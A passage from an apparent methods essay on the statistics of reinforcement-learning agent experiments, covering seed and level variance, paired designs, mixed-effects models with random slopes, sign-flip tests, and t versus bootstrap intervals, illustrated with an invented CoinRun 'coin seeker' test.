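The level term drops out only if the claim is about those 64 levels. For a claim about new levels, they are a random factor, like Clark's words. The term then adds 0.0911/64 to the variance of the mean success rate, a standard error of 3.8 points that more seeds can't reduce. To estimate the memoryless agents' success rate to within 5 points, an experimenter would need at least 140 levels, even with unlimited seeds. So when a game can generate unlimited levels, it is better to use extra episodes on new levels than on replays, because new levels average out differences between levels as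 well as noise.

### When most of the variation is noise

Researchers often reduce a learning curve to whether the agent acquired the task. Reveron-Fonseca tested each agent on 32 levels after every 10,000 training steps and counted the task as acquired once the agent scored at least 75% on two consecutive tests. By this rule, 26 of the 30 agents with memory acquired the task, and none of the agents without memory did.

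The verdicts for individual agents were much less reliable than those totals suggest. When Reveron-Fonseca replayed the saved checkpoints of the 30 agents with memory, the verdict changed for 8 of them. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variance in the verdict, and the interval for the seed's contribution included zero. The sharp cut-off probably explains much of this, because chance results in a few episodes can decide whether an agent with a success rate close to 75% passes or fails.

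Here more episodes can replace training runs to some extent. To detect a 10-point difference in the share of agents that acquire the task, an experimenter needs 93 seeds with one evaluation each, or 46 with three. Noise can also account for most of the measured variation between agents when they are alike. Among the agents without memory, it made up 75% of the variation in the average height of the learning curve, because they all learned at nearly the same pace.

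These percentages come from one task, one algorithm and very small networks, and they measure success at the task, not a choice between goals, so we can't assume they hold for CoinRun. But the same difficulty arises when a test for goals labels each agent a "coin seeker" or not, because agents near the cut-off need many episodes and others need very few. In the five-agent example with a cut-off of 0.5, an agent with a true rate of 0.85 would take the coin in five or fewer of ten episodes only about 1% of the time. Ten episodes per agent would nearly always classify all five correctly, so the remaining 990 add almost nothing to an estimate of how common coin seekers are.

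### Mixed-effects models

In practice, studies rarely have every agent play every level equally often. A mixed-effects model handles such uneven data by estimating fixed and random factors together. The simplest version for agents is y_ij = β + u_i + e_ij, where β is the average for the procedure, u_i is agent i's departure from that average, and e_ij is the error in episode j. Fitting the model estimates the variance of the u_i along with β, so the standard error of β accounts for differences between agents. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, the linguist Baayen recommends such models over separate tests by person and by word.

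Hagmann, Meier and Riezler (2023), in *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research*, used them to re-examine a method for training a model to summarize news articles. The new method's best run scored 44.72 on a measure of overlap with reference summaries, and the baseline's best run scored 44.15. When they included all 30 runs of the new method, from five seeds at each of six settings, its average fell to 41.06, well below the baseline. The new method beat the baseline only when they held its settings fixed at their best values.

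They attribute 0.7% of the variance on this measure to the seed and call that share negligible. It is negligible for the score of one summary, but not for an average over many. Averaging over 1,000 summaries would reduce the residual variance from 0.00464 to about 0.000005 but leave the seed variance at 0.00012. The standard deviation across seeds is about 1.1 points, nearly twice the best run's lead, although an estimate from five seeds is rough.

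A mixed-effects model also doesn't prevent pseudoreplication unless it contains the right terms. The model that Hagmann and colleagues write down for their significance tests has a random effect for each summary but not for each run. It therefore treats all the summaries from one run as separate evidence about the method, which makes the very small p-values hard to trust.

An estimate of seed variance can also be too low if its seed term covers only effects shared by all models. In *DECoVaC*, Boquet, Delisle and colleagues (2019) planned 9,000 trainings of image classifiers and estimated a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points for the seed, against 4.2 for the training settings. They used the same ten seed numbers for every model, and their seed term has one value per number, so it measures only how much a seed number raises or lowers accuracy for all the models alike. There is little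 reason to expect such a shared effect. If a seed helps one model and hurts another, the effect goes into other terms, so 0.6 points probably understates how much retraining any one model changes its accuracy.

### Yes-or-no outcomes

For outcomes such as "took the coin", a logistic mixed model replaces the probability p with its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Log-odds can take any value, so the model can assume a normal distribution of agents without predicting impossible rates:

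ln(p_i/(1 − p_i)) = β + u_i

Averaging the log-odds of the five invented agents and converting back gives a rate of 0.23, with an interval of about 0.04 to 0.70 that no longer includes negative values. But 0.23 now describes a typical agent under the model instead of the average rate, and none of the five agents is close to it. The log-odds still form a cluster and an outlier, so the assumption of a normal distribution fits no better than before.

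In *CircuitLens*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on mathematics problems chosen either at random or by how weakly they activated certain parts of the model. They used only five seeds per method but collected 21,530 graded answers. They analyzed these with a logistic mixed model that lets the benefit of choosing problems by activation differ between seeds. The average benefit was 0.256 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.372 between seeds. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the method would make results worse for about one seed in four. The estimated probability that the average benefit is positive was 91.3%, which is encouraging but far from conclusive.

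A test that counts answers as independent looks much more decisive than a test on the five seeds. For one pair of runs on 1,319 grade-school problems, Chen and colleagues report p = 0.00033. (The exact figure is doubtful, because their counts imply that one of these runs got 87.5% right, which matches none of the five accuracies they list for that method.) The smallest p-value the test on five seeds can produce is 0.0625, however many problems each model answers. If the method made no difference, each seed would be equally likely to favor either side, so all five would agree with probability 2/32.

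On those grade-school problems the average gain was 2.0 points, but one seed gained 6.0 and the other four averaged 1.0. Chen and colleagues are therefore right to report effect sizes without labeling results as significant.

### Too few runs to estimate the variance

A model with a random effect for the seed has to estimate that effect's variance, and a few runs estimate it poorly. If agents' true rates follow a normal distribution and evaluation noise is negligible, the standard deviation estimated from ten runs will fall between 0.55 and 1.45 times the true value in 95% of studies. With five runs the range is 0.35 to 1.67, and with three it is 0.16 to 1.92. These ranges depend only on the number of runs, so more episodes can't narrow them.

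Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, trained ten agents with each of four methods to land a simulated spacecraft with a partner. In tests with artificial partners, the agents played 96,000 episodes. The researchers averaged the episodes for each pairing of agent and partner before calculating intervals, and they note that treating episodes as independent would have made the intervals several times too narrow.

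They also plan a study with 100 human players and a mixed-effects model:

score = average for the method + effect of the player + effect of the particular agent + residual

Each person will play with one agent from each method, and ten people will play with each agent. This is a good design because it spreads the players over 40 agents instead of using one per method. Simmons and colleagues warn that ten agents per method will give an imprecise estimate of the variance between agents, perhaps one they can't distinguish from zero. They argue that the comparison of methods will still be sound because its standard errors come from a model that includes the agent effect. That seems too optimistic, because if the software estimates the variance between agents as zero, which happens fairly often in small samples, the standard errors will be the same as if the agents didn't differ.

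Two methods can partly remedy this problem. Boquet and colleagues used standard corrections that widen intervals when a mixed-effects model rests on few groups. When every agent plays the same number of episodes, a simpler option is to average each agent's results and analyze those averages. This gives the same estimate of the procedure's mean as the basic mixed-effects model, and it makes clear that an analysis of five agents has five data points, even if they played 5,000 episodes in total.

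Neither remedy helps if the sample is missing an important kind of agent. Suppose the experimenter in the invented case had trained only the four agents with rates of 0.10, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.13. Even a correct analysis, with agents as the sample, would have given 0.125 ± 0.033. If one in five agents seeks the coin, four training runs will produce no coin seekers about 41% of the time.

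## How should the same agents and levels be used in both conditions?

Making the coin invisible doesn't change an agent's weights, so each agent can play the same levels in both conditions. In this paired comparison, each agent yields one contrast between its visible-coin and invisible-coin rates. An unpaired comparison uses different agents in each condition, so the experimenter has to train twice as many agents to get the same number per condition.

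### What pairing removes

Suppose five agents respond to the sight of the coin in much the same way but differ in how often they run into it by accident. With the coin invisible, they collect it at rates of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70. With the coin visible, the same agents' rates are 0.43, 0.48, 0.61, 0.66 and 0.82. The differences within each agent have a mean of 0.10 and a standard error of 0.013. If the ten rates had come from ten different agents, the mean difference would still be 0.10, but its standard error would be 0.099, too large to distinguish the effect from chance.

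The improvement comes from the covariance between an agent's rate with the coin visible (V) and its rate with the coin invisible (I). This covariance, Cov(V, I), is positive if agents with a high V also tend to have a high I.

- With a separate group of n agents for each condition, the two means vary independently, so Var(independent) = [Var(V) + Var(I)]/n.
- With the same n agents in both conditions, each contrast has variance Var(V − I) = Var(V) + Var(I) − 2Cov(V, I), and averaging n contrasts divides this by n.

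Subtracting one from the other gives

Var(paired) = Var(independent) − 2Cov(V, I)/n

In the example, the covariance is 0.024, which removes about 98% of the unpaired variance. If the covariance is zero, pairing gives the same precision with half as many agents. If it is negative, the paired estimate is less precise than the unpaired one.

### Why the levels should match

If each condition uses different levels, one condition will by chance get the easier set. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid world, where the variance between levels is 0.0911, drawing a separate set of 64 levels for each condition would give the difference between conditions a standard error of at least √(2 × 0.0911/64), or 5.3 percentage points, no matter how many agents were tested.

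Using the same 64 levels in both conditions removes the error completely if the manipulation has the same effect on every level, but the effect probably varies. An agent will hit a coin directly in its path whether or not it can see the coin, but it may reach a coin on a high ledge only if it is looking for it. These differences remain in the contrast, and only more levels can average them out.

*Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) derives the same limit for language-model agents whose software tools sometimes fail. It splits the variance of an agent's reward into σ²_env, which comes from which tools happen to fail, and a remainder, σ²_pol. The difference in reward between two attempts has variance 2(σ²_env + σ²_pol) if the failures are drawn separately for each attempt, and 2σ²_pol if both attempts have the same failures. The remainder doesn't reflect skill alone, because one attempt may recover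 from a failure that ruins another. Sakib also points out that giving both attempts the same failures helps only when estimating a difference. Likewise, two separate sets of 64 levels would give a better estimate of an average coin rate than one set used twice.

### Keeping the random numbers aligned

Giving both conditions the same seed doesn't guarantee the same levels. The seed determines a fixed sequence of random numbers, which the program reads in order. Suppose the program uses the same sequence to build levels and to choose the agent's actions. If an agent takes 200 steps to finish the first level when the coin is visible and 250 when it is invisible, the program will be at a different point in the sequence when it builds the second level, and the two conditions will use different levels from then on.

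*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate random number generators for the agent and the environment. In its example, one of two agents has a network with an extra output, so it needs more random numbers for its initial weights. If the agent and environment share a generator, the two agents start the task from different positions even though both have seed 0. Separate generators give them the same starting position.

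Even then, the same event in the environment can get different random numbers in the two conditions. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes an epidemic simulation that draws an extra random number for each vaccinated person to decide whether the vaccine works. These extra draws shift every later one, so even a vaccine with zero efficacy changes people's contacts and recovery times. The paper proposes computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 12 meets person 40 on day 3", so that the same event always gets the same number.

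Their vaccine example suggests a simple check for tests of agents. The experimenter runs the coin-hiding code but sets it to leave the coin visible. Every episode should come out exactly as before, apart from rounding differences on graphics processors. If it doesn't, the two runs have probably stopped using the same random numbers for the same events. This doesn't bias the average contrast, but it loses some of the precision that pairing could have provided.

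### Training procedures that share seed numbers

Comparing two training procedures seed by seed is a different kind of pairing. An experimenter might train agents with seeds 1 to 22 under each procedure, then subtract the results for each seed. Each pair consists of two agents that may share only a seed number, and the design doesn't reduce the number of agents that must be trained.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, assume that runs of different algorithms are independent and unpaired, which is correct if every run has its own seed. Patterson and colleagues instead recommend paired tests, since a seed that gives one algorithm a difficult start may do the same to the other. The better choice depends on the covariance between runs that share a seed, which has to be estimated from data.

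Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two versions of an economic simulator in which a government learns to set taxes for 100 households. In one version, the government could also pay a universal basic income. Sharma trained both versions with the same 22 seeds, for 44 runs per objective, and measured national output and wealth inequality. Across seeds, the correlations between the two versions' results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

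When the government's objective combined output and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a standard measure of inequality, by 0.039 (paired 95% interval −0.052 to −0.027). Analyzing the same runs without pairing gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. An unpaired analysis would need roughly 20 times as many runs to produce an interval as narrow as the paired one.

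Sharma suggests that training settles into one of a few tax regimes, that the seed largely determines which one, and that the basic income makes only small adjustments within it. In support, average output typically differed between the two versions of one seed by less than 15% of the variation across seeds. The figure for wealth inequality was 50 to 70%, so the seed had less influence on that outcome.

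These correlations come from a single economic simulator, so they may not hold for agents in mazes or platform games. If two procedures both let an agent rely on either the red or the green color channel, the same seed may or may not lead to the same channel under both. Sharing seed numbers is worth doing because it takes no extra work, but analyzing the results as pairs gives a somewhat wider confidence interval if the correlation is zero. With five pairs, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way, compared with 2.31 for two independent groups of five with equal variances.

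### When agents respond differently

When one agent plays in both conditions, its two results form a pair, but analyzing them as a pair may not increase precision. The five agents that collected a visible coin at an average rate of 0.27 now play the same 1,000 levels with the coin invisible.

| Agent | Coin visible | Coin invisible | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
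| 3 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.270 | 0.116 | 0.154 |
| Standard deviation | 0.325 | 0.011 | 0.333 |

The paired standard error is 0.333/√5, or 0.149. The unpaired formula gives √[(0.325² + 0.011²)/5], or 0.145, so pairing makes the estimate slightly less precise. But pairing requires training only five agents, while an unpaired study with five agents per condition would require ten.

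The slight loss comes from a negative covariance, since the agent with the highest visible rate has the lowest invisible one. This may well be chance, because the invisible rates differ by about as much as evaluation noise alone would produce over 1,000 episodes. Even a perfect positive correlation would have lowered the standard error only to 0.140, because pairing removes only the variation that an agent's two rates share, and these agents hardly differ when the coin is invisible.

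Agents differ in how they respond to the coin, which is called a seed-by-condition interaction. Agent s has a contrast of δ + d_s plus evaluation noise, where δ is the average contrast for the training procedure and d_s is the agent's own departure from it. Anything that raises or lowers both of an agent's rates equally cancels in the subtraction, but d_s doesn't. The variance of the estimated average contrast therefore can't fall below the variance of d_s divided by the number of agents, however much pairing or retesting is done.

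In a test for goals, this interaction is often the most interesting result. When the coin is invisible, agent 4 hits it no more often than the other agents do, so its high rate depends on seeing the coin. Evaluation noise gives each contrast a standard error of about 0.015, which could explain the other four agents' contrasts but not agent 4's contrast of 0.75.

### Random slopes

A mixed-effects model represents this interaction with a random slope. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, write the model for people who respond to two types of word. For agents it becomes

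Y_si = β₀ + S₀s + (β₁ + S₁s)X_i + e_si

Here Y_si is the result of agent s in episode i, and X_i is 1 if the coin is visible and 0 if it is not. β₀ is the average invisible-coin rate, and β₁ is the average contrast. The random intercept S₀s is the agent's departure from β₀, the random slope S₁s is its departure from β₁, and e_si is the remaining error. Barr and colleagues illustrate the two departures with cats that try two recipes. Some cats eat more at every meal (a difference in intercept), and some prefer one recipe (a difference in slope).

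A random intercept alone does not account for agents responding differently to the conditions, although many researchers believe it takes care of repeated measurements. With the five agents, an intercept-only model would treat agent 4's different response as ordinary scatter among 10,000 episodes. The average contrast of 0.154 would then have a standard error of about 0.007, putting it more than 20 standard errors from zero. With a random slope, the standard error is 0.149 and the contrast is about one standard error from zero.

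Barr and colleagues simulated experiments in which every person saw every item in both conditions and the manipulation had no average effect. At a 5% significance threshold, models with only random intercepts gave false positives 44% of the time with 12 items and 50% with 24. Models with random slopes for both people and items stayed at about 6%. Adding test episodes to an agent experiment would likewise raise the false positive rate of an intercept-only model. The model also needs random slopes for levels if the claim covers new levels, because the manipulation affects some levels more than others.

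*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) argues that including every possible slope can greatly reduce power, and recommends keeping only the slopes that the data support, judged by a lenient test. But its simulated experiments had 50 people, and a test on five or ten agents could easily miss a slope that matters. Since agents trained with different seeds are known to respond differently, it is safer to keep the slope for agents whatever the test result.

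With equal numbers of episodes, analyzing one contrast per agent instead of fitting a model automatically allows for differences in slope, but it can't show how much of the spread between contrasts comes from real differences between agents. Barr (2013) explains in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models* that separating slope variance from random error requires repeated observations of each unit in each condition. For agents, this means keeping each episode's result as well as the averages.

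### The sign-flip test

A standard error from five contrasts is hard to interpret when one contrast is 0.75 and the rest are close to zero. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a test in 1935 that doesn't require a normal distribution, and tried it on paired data collected by Charles Darwin, as *Multiple testing* (2026) recounts. If the coin's visibility makes no difference to any agent, the labels "visible" and "invisible" are arbitrary, so a contrast of 0.13 could just as easily have been −0.13. The test uses this symmetry:

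1. Calculate the mean of the n observed contrasts.
2. Go through all 2ⁿ ways of giving each contrast a plus or a minus sign, and calculate the mean each time.
3. The two-sided p-value is the share of these means that are at least as far from zero as the observed one.

With five agents, there are 32 sign patterns. For the contrasts in the table, 12 of them give a mean of at least 0.154 in absolute value, so p = 0.375. Agent 4 accounts for nearly all of the mean, and flipping the other agents' signs barely changes it.

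In the earlier example, where all five contrasts were between 0.06 and 0.13, only two of the 32 sign patterns, all plus and all minus, are as extreme as the observed one. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or 0.0625, the same minimum as for Chen and colleagues' five seeds. With n agents, the minimum is 2/2ⁿ, because reversing every sign leaves the distance from zero unchanged. Six agents can reach 2/64, or 0.031, but only if all six contrasts have the same sign. *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) applies the test to eight differences, so its minimum is 2/256, or 0.008.

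Researchers who use the test should check this minimum before they start training. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes calling an improvement significant only if a confidence interval lies above zero and the sign-flip p-value is below 0.05, and describes the resulting caution as desirable when there are very few differences. But with five or fewer differences, no improvement can be significant under this rule, however large and consistent it is.

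A paired t-test has no such minimum. It gives p ≈ 0.002 for the five similar contrasts because it assumes that contrasts are normally distributed, in which case five such similar values would be very unlikely if the true mean were zero. Five contrasts are too few to check that assumption, and it is clearly wrong for agents like those in the table.

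## Which interval should be put around a result?

For the five agents with contrasts of −0.01, 0.02, 0.00, 0.75 and 0.01, the usual t interval for the average contrast runs from −0.26 to 0.57. The percentile bootstrap, which many reinforcement learning papers use, gives −0.002 to 0.45. Both are nominally 95% intervals, but a reader given the t interval would think that seeing the coin could well discourage agents, while a reader given the bootstrap interval would almost rule that out.

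Researchers can check an interval method by simulating studies with a known true value and measuring the method's coverage, which is the share of intervals that include that value. The published advice looks contradictory because one group warns against bootstrapping fewer than 50 runs, while another finds ten runs per task sufficient.

### Student's and Welch's t intervals

Student's t interval for a mean is

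x̄ ± t · s/√n

where x̄ is the mean of n values, one per run, and s is their standard deviation. The multiplier t would be 1.96 if the experimenter knew the true standard deviation. Because s is only an estimate, t is larger: 4.30 for three runs, 2.78 for five and 2.26 for ten.

The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that their values roughly follow a normal distribution. Normality matters a lot with few runs but less with many, because averages of many values are close to normal anyway. Patterson and colleagues point out that two runs are enough to compute a valid interval if the data are normal, but not to judge whether they are.

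Many papers plot a band of one standard error instead, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do with eight seeds. For eight normally distributed values, that band is only a 65% confidence interval.

If one agent plays in both conditions, the values in the formula are the agents' contrasts. Comparing two separately trained groups, such as the contrasts of agents from two training procedures, calls for Welch's version, which allows the groups to have different variances:

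(x̄₁ − x̄₂) ± t_ν · √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

ν = (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [s₁⁴/(n₁²(n₁ − 1)) + s₂⁴/(n₂²(n₂ − 1))]

The degrees of freedom, ν, reflect how much information the runs give about the spread, and a smaller ν means a larger multiplier. With n runs in each group, ν is close to n − 1 if one group has nearly all the variance and equals 2n − 2 if the variances are equal.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas and colleagues compare two ways of adding randomness to an agent during training, with five runs each. The two variants had means of 3,523 and 4,905 and standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The standard error of the difference is 745, and with ν = 7.4 degrees of freedom the multiplier is 2.34. The 95% interval for the difference of 1,382 therefore runs from −364 to 3,128. Because it includes zero, five runs per variant are not enough to tell which is better.

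### The percentile bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the normal distribution with the observed sample. For the five contrasts it works like this:

1. Draw five contrasts at random from the five observed ones, putting each back before the next draw. Some agents will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the mean of the five drawn values.
3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means as the 95% interval.

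With only a few runs, a computer can go through every possible resample instead of drawing at random. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) does this for four runs, which have 4⁴ = 256 resamples. Five runs have 5⁵ = 3,125.

About a third of those 3,125 resamples leave out agent 4, whose contrast is 0.75, and have means close to zero. Another 41% include it once and have means near 0.15. The lower limit of −0.002 comes from the resamples without agent 4, so it depends only on tiny differences among the other four agents. If agent 1's contrast had been 0.01 instead of −0.01, a change well within evaluation noise, the lower limit would be 0.006 and the result would count as significant.

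Even for well-behaved data, the percentile bootstrap gives intervals that are too narrow when there are few runs. The variance of the resampled means is on average only (n − 1)/n of the true variance of the mean. The method also lacks the t multiplier, which widens an interval to allow for uncertainty in the estimated spread.

With three runs, there are 27 possible bootstrap resamples. One of them, or 3.7%, is the smallest value drawn three times, so the 2.5th percentile is the smallest value. Likewise, the 97.5th percentile is the largest value, and the "95% interval" is the range of the data. If the distribution is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval's coverage is 75%.

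The approximate figures below are for a single group of normally distributed values. The middle columns show how many standard errors each interval extends to either side of the mean.

| Runs | t interval | Percentile bootstrap | Coverage of the bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 1.6 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 1.86 | 90% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 1.91 | 93% |
| 50 | 2.01 | 1.94 | 94% |

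Patterson and colleagues nevertheless recommend the bootstrap by default, and t intervals only for data that look normal. They argue that the bootstrap needs few assumptions but more data to give narrow intervals. With few runs, however, bootstrap intervals are too narrow.

### An algorithm compared with itself

Colas and colleagues got their false positive when they compared an algorithm with itself, using five seeds per side. The algorithm was DDPG, a standard method for movement tasks, and both sides ran the same implementation.

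To measure the false positive rate, they repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 runs of one algorithm and tested for a difference between them. With five runs per group, the bootstrap found a false difference in about 10% of comparisons and Welch's test in slightly more than 5%. They recommended Welch's test with a threshold stricter than 0.05 and advised against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

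A year later, in their *Hitchhiker's Guide*, Colas and colleagues extended the check to normal, skewed and two-peaked distributions, and to 192 real runs of each of two algorithms. They shifted the distributions to make the true averages equal, drew samples and counted the false positives. The bootstrap's false-positive rate was far too high unless the samples had more than about 40 runs, and they concluded that it should not be used with fewer than 50.

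Their power tables show how unreliable the bootstrap is here. When the true difference was half a standard deviation, the bootstrap detected it in 30% of comparisons with two runs per side but only 21% with five. More data doesn't make a method less sensitive; most of the detections with two runs were of the kind the bootstrap would also have made if there had been no difference. Welch's test detected the difference in 2% of comparisons with two runs per side and 9% with five.

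Welch's test had problems too. Its false positive rate was about 10%, even in large samples, when a skewed distribution was compared with a normal one with a smaller spread. Colas and colleagues therefore suggest a significance threshold such as 0.01 when the shape of the distributions is in doubt.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the 2018 result as a calibration warning specific to that study, not a reason to always prefer one test over another. That is fair for the exact rate of 10%, which came from one algorithm on one task. But the bootstrap's intervals are also too narrow in small samples of normal data, so the problem isn't limited to that experiment.

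The advice against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs is less convincing. A permutation test shuffles the group labels and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. Three runs per side can be labeled in 20 ways, and swapping the two groups gives an equally large difference, so a two-sided p-value can't be below 2/20, or 0.10. At a 5% threshold, the test should therefore never detect a difference. In the tables of Colas and colleagues, it detects one in 12% of comparisons when the true difference is half a standard deviation, and in 59% when it is two standard deviations. Their program apparently counted only labelings strictly more extreme than the real one, which gives a p-value of zero whenever the real labeling is the most extreme.

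A correctly counted test doesn't produce too many false positives when the two distributions are identical, but it has no power when the sample is very small, as with the sign-flip test on five agents.

### Why ten runs were enough for 26 games

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) studies a benchmark of 26 Atari games, for which researchers usually report one summary score, and recommends a stratified bootstrap. This method resamples each game's runs separately, drawing with replacement as many runs as the game originally had, and then calculates the summary score from the resampled runs of all 26 games. The procedure is repeated 50,000 times, and percentiles of the resulting scores give the ends of the interval.

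In a test of the method, the summary of 200 runs per game of one algorithm served as the true value. An interval was then calculated from each of 10,000 smaller sets of those runs. With ten runs per game, the percentile intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With three, they were too narrow. More elaborate bootstrap methods did no better than simple percentiles.

Ten runs on each of 26 games give 260 separately trained agents. If one game's runs happen to agree too closely, the interval becomes too narrow, but another game's runs will probably be too spread out, so these errors largely cancel. The average over so many games is also close to normally distributed, even if the scores in each game are not. The remaining error is that every game's estimated variance is too small by a factor of (n − 1)/n. For a mean over many games with normally distributed scores, that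 alone would give coverage of about 89% with three runs per game, 92% with five and 94% with ten.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested bootstrap intervals for single games, where their results broadly agree with those of Colas and colleagues. They conclude that such intervals need at least 20 to 30 runs. Even with 30 runs, coverage was still below 95% for many games.

A study with one environment and two test conditions resembles a single Atari game, since each agent contributes one contrast. Adding test levels or objects doesn't make the study resemble the full set of 26 games, because each of those games had its own agents.

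The stratified bootstrap would suit an experimenter who trains separate agents in each of 20 kinds of maze and wants the average contrast across them. The interval would apply only to new runs in those 20 kinds of maze. To make a claim about other kinds, the experimenter has to resample the kinds of maze as well as the runs. Agarwal and colleagues did this with Atari games and got much wider intervals.

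### Resampling agents, then episodes

A hierarchical bootstrap draws agents with replacement, then draws episodes with replacement from each chosen agent. Saravanan (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, tests it on simulated recordings of neurons, which have the same nested structure. *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, a study of disease tests in pigs, distinguishes the hierarchical bootstrap from the cluster bootstrap, which draws subjects with replacement and keeps all of each subject's observations.

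For contrasts, the second step should draw levels and keep each level's visible-coin and invisible-coin results together. Otherwise the interval loses the benefit of using the same levels in both conditions.

The second step is often unnecessary. Agents' measured rates already differ partly because of evaluation noise, so drawing agents alone accounts for that noise, and drawing episodes as well counts it twice. In the earlier notation, the variance of the resampled means becomes roughly σ_b²/n + 2σ_w²/(nm) instead of σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nm). With 1,000 episodes per agent, the double counting makes almost no difference. If each agent plays few episodes and the agents are nearly alike, it makes the interval up to about 40% too wide.

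Resampling levels matters when all agents play the same ones and the claim covers new levels. Each repetition must then draw one set of levels and use it for every agent. If it draws a separate set for each agent, an unusually easy set for one will tend to cancel an unusually hard set for another, and the interval won't reflect the chance that the shared levels were easy for every agent.

Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, tested a bootstrap of this kind. They simulated classifiers from two equally good training methods, all evaluated on the same images, and checked how often a 95% interval for the difference included zero. When the seed mattered most, intervals from resampling only the images included zero about 53% of the time, regardless of the number of runs. Resampling both runs and images raised this to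 83.5% with two runs per method and 94 to 95% with five to eight.

These figures seem inconsistent with the table above, in which five runs give 85%. They differ partly because two groups give more information about the spread than one, and partly because double-counted noise widened the intervals and offset some of the bootstrap's error. When Knopov and Shvai reduced that noise by making the runs' scores for each image more alike, coverage fell to 72.5% with two runs and 89.7% with five. These lower figures are probably the better guide for agents tested on a thousand episodes, which have little evaluation noise. The simulated seed effects also followed a normal distribution, which is more favorable than a sample with one coin seeker among five agents.

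Researchers still use the bootstrap with very few runs. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), on training language-model agents, applies a hierarchical bootstrap to three seeds in each of three environments, and all three intervals exclude zero. The paper acknowledges that coverage is only approximate with three seeds. If all three seeds favor the new method, resampling them can produce a mean below zero only through noise in the test items. Yet even if the new method made no difference, all three seeds would point in the same direction a quarter of the time. The paper gives more weight to the new method's advantage in all nine comparisons. If the comparisons are independent, all nine would point in the same direction by chance only once in 256 times, so this is good evidence of a benefit across the three environments together.

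### Failures that the sample misses

An interval cannot account for a kind of agent that is missing from the sample unless its assumptions allow for such agents. Patterson and colleagues demonstrate this with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, on a small task called PuddleWorld. About 5% of runs fail badly, so the chance that ten runs include no failures is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

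In their example, all ten runs went well, so the average was too high and the spread was too small. Four of the five intervals excluded the true mean, which they had estimated from 250 runs. Only the Bernstein interval included it. That interval makes minimal assumptions about the distribution, and it covered most of the possible values. With it, they needed as many as 1,000 runs to distinguish DQN from another algorithm, compared with 30 for the percentile bootstrap.

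Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals in this case, and 30 for an accurate mean. These numbers shouldn't be treated as a general rule, because if 5% of runs fail, there is a 36% chance that 20 runs contain no failures and a 21% chance that 30 contain none.

A narrow interval from a few runs can mean only that those runs happened to agree. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for training agents under safety constraints, reports results from 20 seeds in each of eight environments. In two environments, the first three seeds gave such similar results that their interval was narrower than the interval from all 20. In the hardest environments, the interval from 20 seeds still extended about 30% of the mean to each side, because agents occasionally failed to learn.

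In tests for goals, the rare agents may be the ones with a different goal. Suppose 20% of agents are coin seekers with a contrast of 0.75 and the rest have contrasts close to zero, so the true average is 0.15. Five runs contain no coin seekers 33% of the time, and both the t interval and the bootstrap interval then cover only a small region around zero and miss the true average. The t interval therefore contains the true average about 67% of the time, and the bootstrap interval can't do better.

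### Significance tests or intervals?

Colas and colleagues argue that anyone who claims one algorithm outperforms another should support the claim with a statistical test. Before running the test, the researcher sets a threshold for how often they accept finding a difference when there is none. Researchers who make many comparisons can lower this threshold, for instance by dividing it by the number of comparisons. Without such rules, researchers can easily find a difference somewhere and explain it afterwards.

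Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the size of the effect with an interval around it. They advise against significance tests because these divide results into significant and not significant, and people misread both labels. Readers take a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect when the study may have been too small to detect one. With enough data, even a trivial effect becomes significant.

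A 95% t interval excludes zero exactly when the matching t-test gives p < 0.05, so replacing the test with the interval doesn't make false positives rarer. Agarwal and colleagues use an interval as a test too, calling an improvement significant when the interval for the probability of improvement excludes 50%. But an interval is more informative than a p-value. For the five agents, p is about 0.36, and the interval from −0.26 to 0.57 shows that the study has ruled out very little.

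Avoiding p-values can also hide the weakness of a small sample, which a permutation test makes obvious. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) trained three agents per method, so its one-sided permutation test could not give a p-value below 1/20, or 0.05. The paper therefore interprets its results through effect sizes and bootstrap intervals. But for normally distributed scores, a bootstrap interval for the difference between two groups of three covers the true difference only about 82% of the time, so it looks more informative than it is.

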